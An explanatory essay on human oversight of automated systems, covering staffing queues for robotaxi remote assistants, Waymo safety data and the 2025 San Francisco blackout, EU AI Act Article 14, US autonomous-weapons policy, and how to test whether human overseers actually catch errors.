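Each tester in the Claude Code study watched a single agent. A company saves more labour if each person helps many machines and steps in only when one signals for help. Operators of robotaxis (driverless taxis) work this way. But a machine may have to wait while the person helps another.

### Workload and waiting

A help centre's workload is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each takes. If 100 vehicles each need help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, the centre has 200 minutes of work an hour. That is about 3.3 people's work, so four assistants would be busy 83% of the time.

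Four people can do this work, but requests arrive at random, and a vehicle will often find all four busy. Call centres estimate the waiting time with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to driverless cars. If *A* is the workload and *N* the number of assistants, the chance *P* that a request has to wait is

*P* = *X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

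With *A* = 3.33 and *N* = 4, *X* is 30.9 and the other terms add up to 16.1, so *P* is 66%. The average wait is *P* × *t*/(*N* − *A*), where *t* is the average handling time. Here it is about two minutes, as long as the help itself. *N* − *A* is the spare capacity, and the wait grows without limit as it shrinks to zero. With four assistants:

| Requests per hour | Assistants busy | Average wait |
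|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| 116 | 97% | 14 minutes |
| 120 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

A fifth assistant would cut the wait at 100 requests an hour from two minutes to 24 seconds. A larger fleet also shortens the wait, as long as the vehicles need help at unrelated times. With 1,000 vehicles and 40 assistants, the assistants are still busy 83% of the time, but the average wait is only about three seconds, because a busy moment in one part of the fleet usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere.

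Now suppose every vehicle starts asking for help five times as often. The four assistants initially get 500 requests an hour and can answer 120, so a queue builds. Vehicles that have stopped to wait send no new requests, so the queue levels off when about 76 of the 100 vehicles are stopped, either waiting or getting help. The other 24, each asking five times an hour, send the 120 requests an hour that the assistants can answer. Each request then takes about 38 minutes, including the wait. After the vehicles return to their usual rate of requests, the assistants need roughly another 80 minutes to clear the queue.

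Seventeen assistants could keep up with the surge. On an ordinary day they would be busy 20% of the time.

### How many machines one person can manage

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage. A common estimate divides the time a robot can work without attention by the time the person spends on it at each contact, then adds one for the robot the person is helping. If a vehicle drives alone for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the estimate is 58/2 + 1 = 30 vehicles.

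This fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that robots never need help at the same time and that the person switches between them instantly. If requests arrive at random, an assistant responsible for 30 such vehicles would be busy a little under 90% of the time, and on average about four vehicles would be standing still, either waiting for help or getting it. If an assistant needs 30 seconds to understand each new scene, this limit falls to 57.5/2.5 + 1 = 24.

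The number of machines one person can help depends heavily on how often they request help. Goodall assumed one request per 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California switched out of automated driving in 2018, and five minutes of help each time. With those assumptions, the fan-out formula gives more than 4,700 cars per person. Goodall estimated that all driving in the United States would need 19,072 people working in shifts. But those test cars had a driver on board, and a driverless car that requests help whenever it is slightly uncertain will do so much more often.

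Staffing also depends on the form of the help. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a system in which a car that meets a difficulty simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends them all at once to different people, so that an answer is ready for whichever one happens. If a car sends 20 one-minute tasks at once every 20 minutes, the work averages out to one person's workload, but 20 people must be free for all the tasks to start immediately. Using 2018 data, Daw and colleagues still found that remote centres needed far fewer staff than putting a safety driver in every car.

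### What remote assistants do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run or test driverless vehicles to ask about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it. All seven said the vehicle's software would reject unsafe advice. The delays in the table are one-way transmission times from the companies' answers, which Markey's office collected in the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

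| Company | What remote staff can do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve the vehicle's proposal | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Suggest a path or approve the vehicle's plan | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
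| Waymo | Advise, for example by suggesting a path | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Suggest a path or assess the scene | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

Markey's office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. By the phase margin formula, a longer delay reduces the stability margin when a person steers remotely. When a person only gives advice, the transmission time matters less than the seconds they need to look at the scene and answer. The main risks are that the scene changes before the answer arrives or that the advice is wrong. The software does not always reject bad advice. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo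 car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistants' false-override rate matters as it does for any reviewer, but no company has told Markey what it is.

#### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles get remote help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures that put a rough upper limit on assistant time per ride. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars drove about ten miles for each ride, including the miles between passengers, so the assistants cannot have been watching most of the driving.

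The number of requests could still be high, since 1.8 minutes per ride is enough for about ten answers of ten seconds each. Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional reported that obstacles such as a badly parked vehicle accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that Motional's vehicles handle those obstacles better, but not whether the total number of interactions fell.

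### What crash rates show about the human part

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

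The figures for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo adjusted them to account for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and, in the any-injury row, for unreported crashes. Waymo chose the method, but other researchers can check the results because the data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency.

A study by Teoh and others (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited in Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. An insurance comparison over 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance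 features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

All of these compare a car that can call on remote help with a person driving alone, so they measure the machine and its remote helper together. Nobody has measured the machine alone. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the combined safety of the robotaxi and its remote assistants is the right thing to judge. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether to allow the service, but a company can't use the combined result to predict what would happen if it halved its remote staff.

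Remote assistants probably prevent few crashes directly, because an answer that takes seconds comes too late for an emergency stop. They may prevent some indirectly, because a car that can stop and request help does not have to proceed on a guess. Without that help, the software might take more risks or abandon trips more often.

Federal crash data do not help separate the two. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the operator type for its driverless cars, while Cruise, another robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Of the 456 crashes marked "None" between 2021 and 2024, 455 were Waymo's. The entry reflects how each company fills in the form and doesn't show whether anyone was giving advice at the time.

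#### With and without a monitor on board

Researchers can try to get round this by comparing driverless cars with cars that have a safety monitor on board. Chen and Shladover (2024), as described in the paper on insurance pricing, compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, and driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise. Such comparisons need care because companies tend to put monitors in the cars with the newest software or on unfamiliar streets. If those cars crash more, the monitor may not be the reason.

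Injury counts are also biased, because a monitor is one more person who can get hurt. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in the crash reports were empty, compared with 3% of the supervised ones. Among driverless crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 14% of those where the car was empty and 44% of those where it was occupied. A service could therefore lower its injury rate by removing the monitor, even if its cars drove the same way.

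Waymo's own records probably contain better evidence. The software often settles a question before the assistant answers, so the company could compare the two answers and check which was right. That would give estimates of *h* and *f* without putting anyone at risk.

### The San Francisco power cut

Crash statistics also leave out cars that stop safely but block the road. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The company suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

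Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still occasionally request a confirmation check before it crosses, and Autonomous Vehicle International specifies that the check comes from a human. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers, and Waymo acknowledges that these delays added to the congestion in some cases.

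Waymo introduced the checks out of caution in its early days and says they worked in smaller outages. It blames most of the gridlock on the number of lights that failed, which also forced the police to direct traffic by hand. The company's account omits how many requests the cars sent and how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell how much of the blockage came from waiting for people.

The total work may not have been very large. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the checks would have taken about 58 hours. Seventy assistants, the number on duty two months later, could do that in 50 minutes with no other work and requests arriving one after another. But the requests came together, on top of the usual ones. A car waiting at a junction also blocks the vehicles behind it, which may then meet odd situations and need help too.

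Waymo updated its software to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised better emergency planning with the city and more training for police and fire crews, but it did not announce more assistants.

### One cause, many requests

The queue formula assumes that each vehicle gets into difficulty for its own reasons. On that assumption, more than ten vehicles in the fleet of 100 would need help at once less than 0.1% of the time. But a power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty map affects all of them together, and they respond alike because they run the same software. Operators are then least available when the vehicles are most uncertain. Goodall gives an extreme case in which all 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston need a remote driver during a lockdown. The 19,072 operators who would be enough for the whole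 country in normal times could not serve the city.

The same thing can happen outside traffic. A developer may comfortably supervise 20 coding agents until a shared test server fails and all 20 stop to ask the same question.

Extra staff are expensive because, like the 17 assistants, they would be idle on most days. Zoox takes a cheaper approach. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, calls in more staff or passes work to another centre. Fewer cars make fewer requests, but those already on the road still need somewhere to stop. When requests queue, a car blocking a junction is more urgent than one at the kerb. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that picks out the vehicles most likely to need an operator and summarises each one's situation.

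A company can also let the cars decide more by themselves when the queue is long. Fewer questions are worth asking under the ask-or-act calculation when an answer takes 38 minutes instead of 30 seconds. But the cars then act alone in conditions they have rarely encountered, where their confidence estimates are least reliable.

Requests with a shared cause often have the same answer, so they are easier to handle than the same number of unrelated requests. Once one assistant has confirmed that the traffic lights in a district are out, further requests about them add almost no information. Waymo's update gives this information to the whole fleet, but a wrong answer would also reach the whole fleet. If an assistant wrongly confirms that a single junction is dark, one car makes a mistake, whereas a wrong outage report could affect every car in the district before anyone notices.

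## What the law requires of human oversight and how to test it

Robotaxi companies could decline to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles get remote help, because a senator's letter does not oblige anyone to answer. In the European Union, the AI Act will require companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not set a measure of whether the oversight works.

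### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to decide who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the safeguards, or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

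- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a person could be in the loop or only on it. A safe halt may also be hard to define. The Waymo cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut were probably safe for their passengers, but they blocked the street for everyone else.

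Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors were unrelated, both would confirm 9% of false matches. But their errors could be correlated because both are looking at the same blurred picture, and with a correlation of 0.5 the figure would be 19.5%. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate.

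The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into law. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The provider can warn about it in a manual, but the deployer decides how many outputs each person must check per hour. Awareness is also hard to verify, because an overseer who has passed a course on automation bias may still approve a wrong output when tired.

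These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the AI Omnibus amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, which the industry body Leaseurope also reports.

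### Human judgment in the US weapons directive

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This requirement is looser than it may sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. People have to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who makes those decisions before launch could apparently satisfy the rule even if nobody can intervene afterwards. US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

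The directive requires developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get the operator's input. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields them.

Weapons exempt from this senior review include operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are also exempt, but if software proposes those targets, the person may do little more than accept them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

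Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for keeping the 2012 version's phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. The wording may have changed since. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some ban decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that staff be able to override the machine, and others require "meaningful" human input.

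People cannot do what policies requiring human oversight expect of them. They accept wrong recommendations, override right ones, and cannot reliably tell which is which. This makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because an agency can point to the official who signs each decision as a reason to adopt a system that nobody would trust to run alone. When the system makes a mistake, the agency or the vendor can blame the official.

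Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends refusing claims, and 20% of its refusals are wrong. Nobody would let it refuse claims automatically, so the office has an officer approve each refusal. The officer catches 15% of the wrong refusals, about the rate at which testers blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Of 10,000 refusals, 2,000 are wrong and the officer corrects 300, so 1,700 people are wrongly refused benefits by a system that was considered acceptable only because an officer approves its decisions.

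How much this matters depends on what would happen without the rule. If the office would otherwise let the software refuse claims by itself, 300 people are better off. If the office would otherwise keep its old procedure, the comparison is with that procedure's errors, and the rule may have helped bring in a worse one.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the system. Green does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms run alone.

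### Overseers and discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment on a kind of error that Article 14 is partly meant to prevent. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

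The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

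One likely reason for the result is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50% of the men and 40% of equally qualified women. Each recommendation can look reasonable, because the tool also rejects half the men. Someone comparing the two rates would need about 400 candidates of each sex to have an 80% chance of finding the gap. A recruiter who sees ten applications a day, one at a time, cannot make that comparison in their head, but someone could make it by counting all the tool's recommendations.

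The experiment used artificial decisions, and recruiters may look more closely when they have to work with the person they hire. The study is still good evidence against relying on an overseer to catch this kind of error, because the participants did such work for a living. Correcting the software helped more than asking people to correct its advice.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Catching errors is only one reason for human oversight, and some of the others survive Green's objection better.

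#### Accountability

Someone should have to answer for a decision that harms a person. Unlike software, an official can explain a refusal and lose their job over it. The White House memorandum similarly requires military commanders to remain responsible for meeting their legal obligations when they use AI.

Holding a person accountable works only if they had real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could hardly influence, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who approves 200 refusals a day is in roughly that position. The manager who bought the software and set the pace had more control, so accountability does not require a signature on each case.

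#### The right to contest a decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. The human then sees only cases in which someone has objected, often with new information, and this makes a large difference in the break-even formula.

Suppose the benefits software improves and only 2% of its 10,000 refusals are wrong, or 200. If 40% of the people it wrongly refused contest the decision, and 3% of those it rightly refused do too, there are 374 objections, of which 80 (21%) are justified. Take the reviewer from the earlier examples, who fixes 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 2% of right ones:

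| Officer reviews | Wrong refusals fixed | Right refusals spoiled | Errors left, from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 120 | 196 | 276 |
| Only contested refusals | 48 | 6 | 158 |

The total number of errors falls if the office reviews only the objections and rises if it reviews everything. But the 120 people who were wrongly refused and did not object get no help. They may be the ones least able to fill in a form, so the office should also check a random sample of uncontested refusals.

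#### Failures that no test foresaw

Testers can only look for failures they have thought of, but a person overseeing the system may notice one that nobody imagined, as Petrov did with the false missile alarm. The evidence that people usually notice is weak, since most participants in the heart-sound study missed the AI's decline. Still, the chance that someone will notice is a good reason to have a stop button and someone with the authority to press it, and a rarely used button adds few false overrides. That chance is a much weaker reason to have someone approve every output, because hundreds of routine approvals may leave that person less alert when something strange happens.

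### How to test an oversight arrangement

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its officers improve on the software. The test could work like this:

1. Collect old claims for which experts have settled the right answer.
2. Randomly assign some officers to decide claims alone and others to decide them with the software. Run the software alone on the same claims.
3. Plant errors by replacing some right recommendations with wrong ones. Copies of the software's real mistakes are best, because invented errors may be easier to spot.
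4. Change the conditions partway through, for example by making the software worse at one type of claim, and record how long officers take to report it.
5. Record the software's recommendation, the officer's decision and the right answer for every claim. This gives the share of errors the officers fix (*h*) and their rate of false overrides (*f*).
6. Make the sessions as long as a real working day.

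The change in step 4 should come at a different time for each officer. Otherwise the office could not tell whether a drop in detection came from tiredness or from the new conditions. The longer sessions matter because a short test could miss a decline like the one in Anthropic's study, where testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

#### How many errors the test needs

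The number of errors needed to measure a detection rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

For a rate near 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or about 384 errors. A rate near 50% needs the largest sample, so 384 is enough for any other rate. The table shows the number of claims that officers must review to encounter 384 errors, assuming two minutes a claim. The last column shows how many errors the ideal reviewer in the earlier signal detection example would catch.

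| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Claims needed | Hours of review | Errors the ideal reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no planted errors) | 38,400 | 1,280 | 10% |
| 10% | 3,840 | 128 | 46% |
| 20% | 1,920 | 64 | 62% |

Planting errors makes the test ten or twenty times shorter but changes the result. A reviewer who meets more errors becomes more suspicious, which raises both *h* and *f*. The ideal reviewer's break-even point is about 3.7% when 10% of the recommendations are wrong, and about 0.5% when 1% are. A test with 10% planted errors would therefore suggest that the reviewer worsens the decisions of a machine with a 1% error rate, when the reviewer would improve them slightly.

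The office can avoid this by planting errors at a low rate in everyday work. If ten officers together handle 2,000 claims a day and one claim in 200 contains a planted error, they see ten a day and reach 384 in about eight weeks. The share of wrong recommendations rises only from 1% to about 1.5%, and the officers spend 13 hours in total on the planted claims. The system has to intercept these claims after the decision so that no real claimant loses money. Experts can estimate *f* by checking a sample of the officers' real overrides.

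#### Testing for other workplaces

That result describes those ten officers. Officers differ in how carefully they check, so a provider needs a larger sample to predict how officers elsewhere will do. Twenty errors seen by one officer give less information than twenty seen by different officers. If each officer sees *m* errors and results from the same officer have a correlation of ρ, the sample must be 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if all the results were independent.

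With ρ = 0.1 and 20 planted errors among the 200 claims of a working day, the factor is 2.9. The test then needs about 1,110 errors and 56 officers. At a hypothetical €50 an hour, their time costs about €19,000, and a group of the same size working without the software costs the same. Without planted errors, each officer would meet only two errors a day, so each group would need 211 officers and cost about €70,000. The experts who settle the right answers may cost more than the officers.

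### What a regulator could require

Regulators could check compliance with Article 14 by asking for documents, such as a training certificate and a photograph of the stop button, or by measuring what overseers do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that checklists are simple but may not show that oversight works, while experiments take more resources and depend on the context. Since Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, a regulator could accept a checklist for low-stakes uses and require measurements where errors can cause serious harm.

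A company could first have to state what its overseer is for, because each purpose needs its own test:

| Purpose of the person | What the company would measure |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | *h* and *f*, with planted errors at close to the real error rate |
| Reviewing objections | Time to an answer, and how many wrong decisions the review reverses |
| Stopping a system that misbehaves | Time from a staged fault to a safe halt, in unannounced drills |

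A regulator testing error-catching should not set a pass mark for *h* alone, because officers could meet it by overriding everything that looked doubtful, and the extra false overrides might do more harm than the caught errors would have done. It could instead ask the company to show, with the break-even formula and the harm of each kind of error, that the check improves the result. The company should not choose the planted errors by itself, since it could pick easy ones. An independent laboratory could draw them from reported incidents.

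The provider could run the three-way comparison before it sells the system, and deployers could then plant errors in daily work. That way, a town hall with three officers would not have to pay for a trial with more than a hundred people. The provider would have to repeat its test after a major upgrade, because an upgrade changes both how often the system errs and which errors are left for people to find. A small deployer's results would still be rough. If one claim in 200 were planted, the town hall would need more than six months to reach 384 errors, so it might settle for a margin of 10 points, which needs only 96.

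Failing the test should have consequences, because otherwise the test would do little to address Green's objection. If overseers catch too few errors, the company could add an automatic check, send them only the doubtful cases, or show that the system is safe enough without them. If it can do none of these, the regulator should not count the overseers as a safeguard, and the system may have to stay out of use.

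The regulator would also need staff who can judge these tests, and a government body can easily have too few. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. The division that helps to teach those guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.
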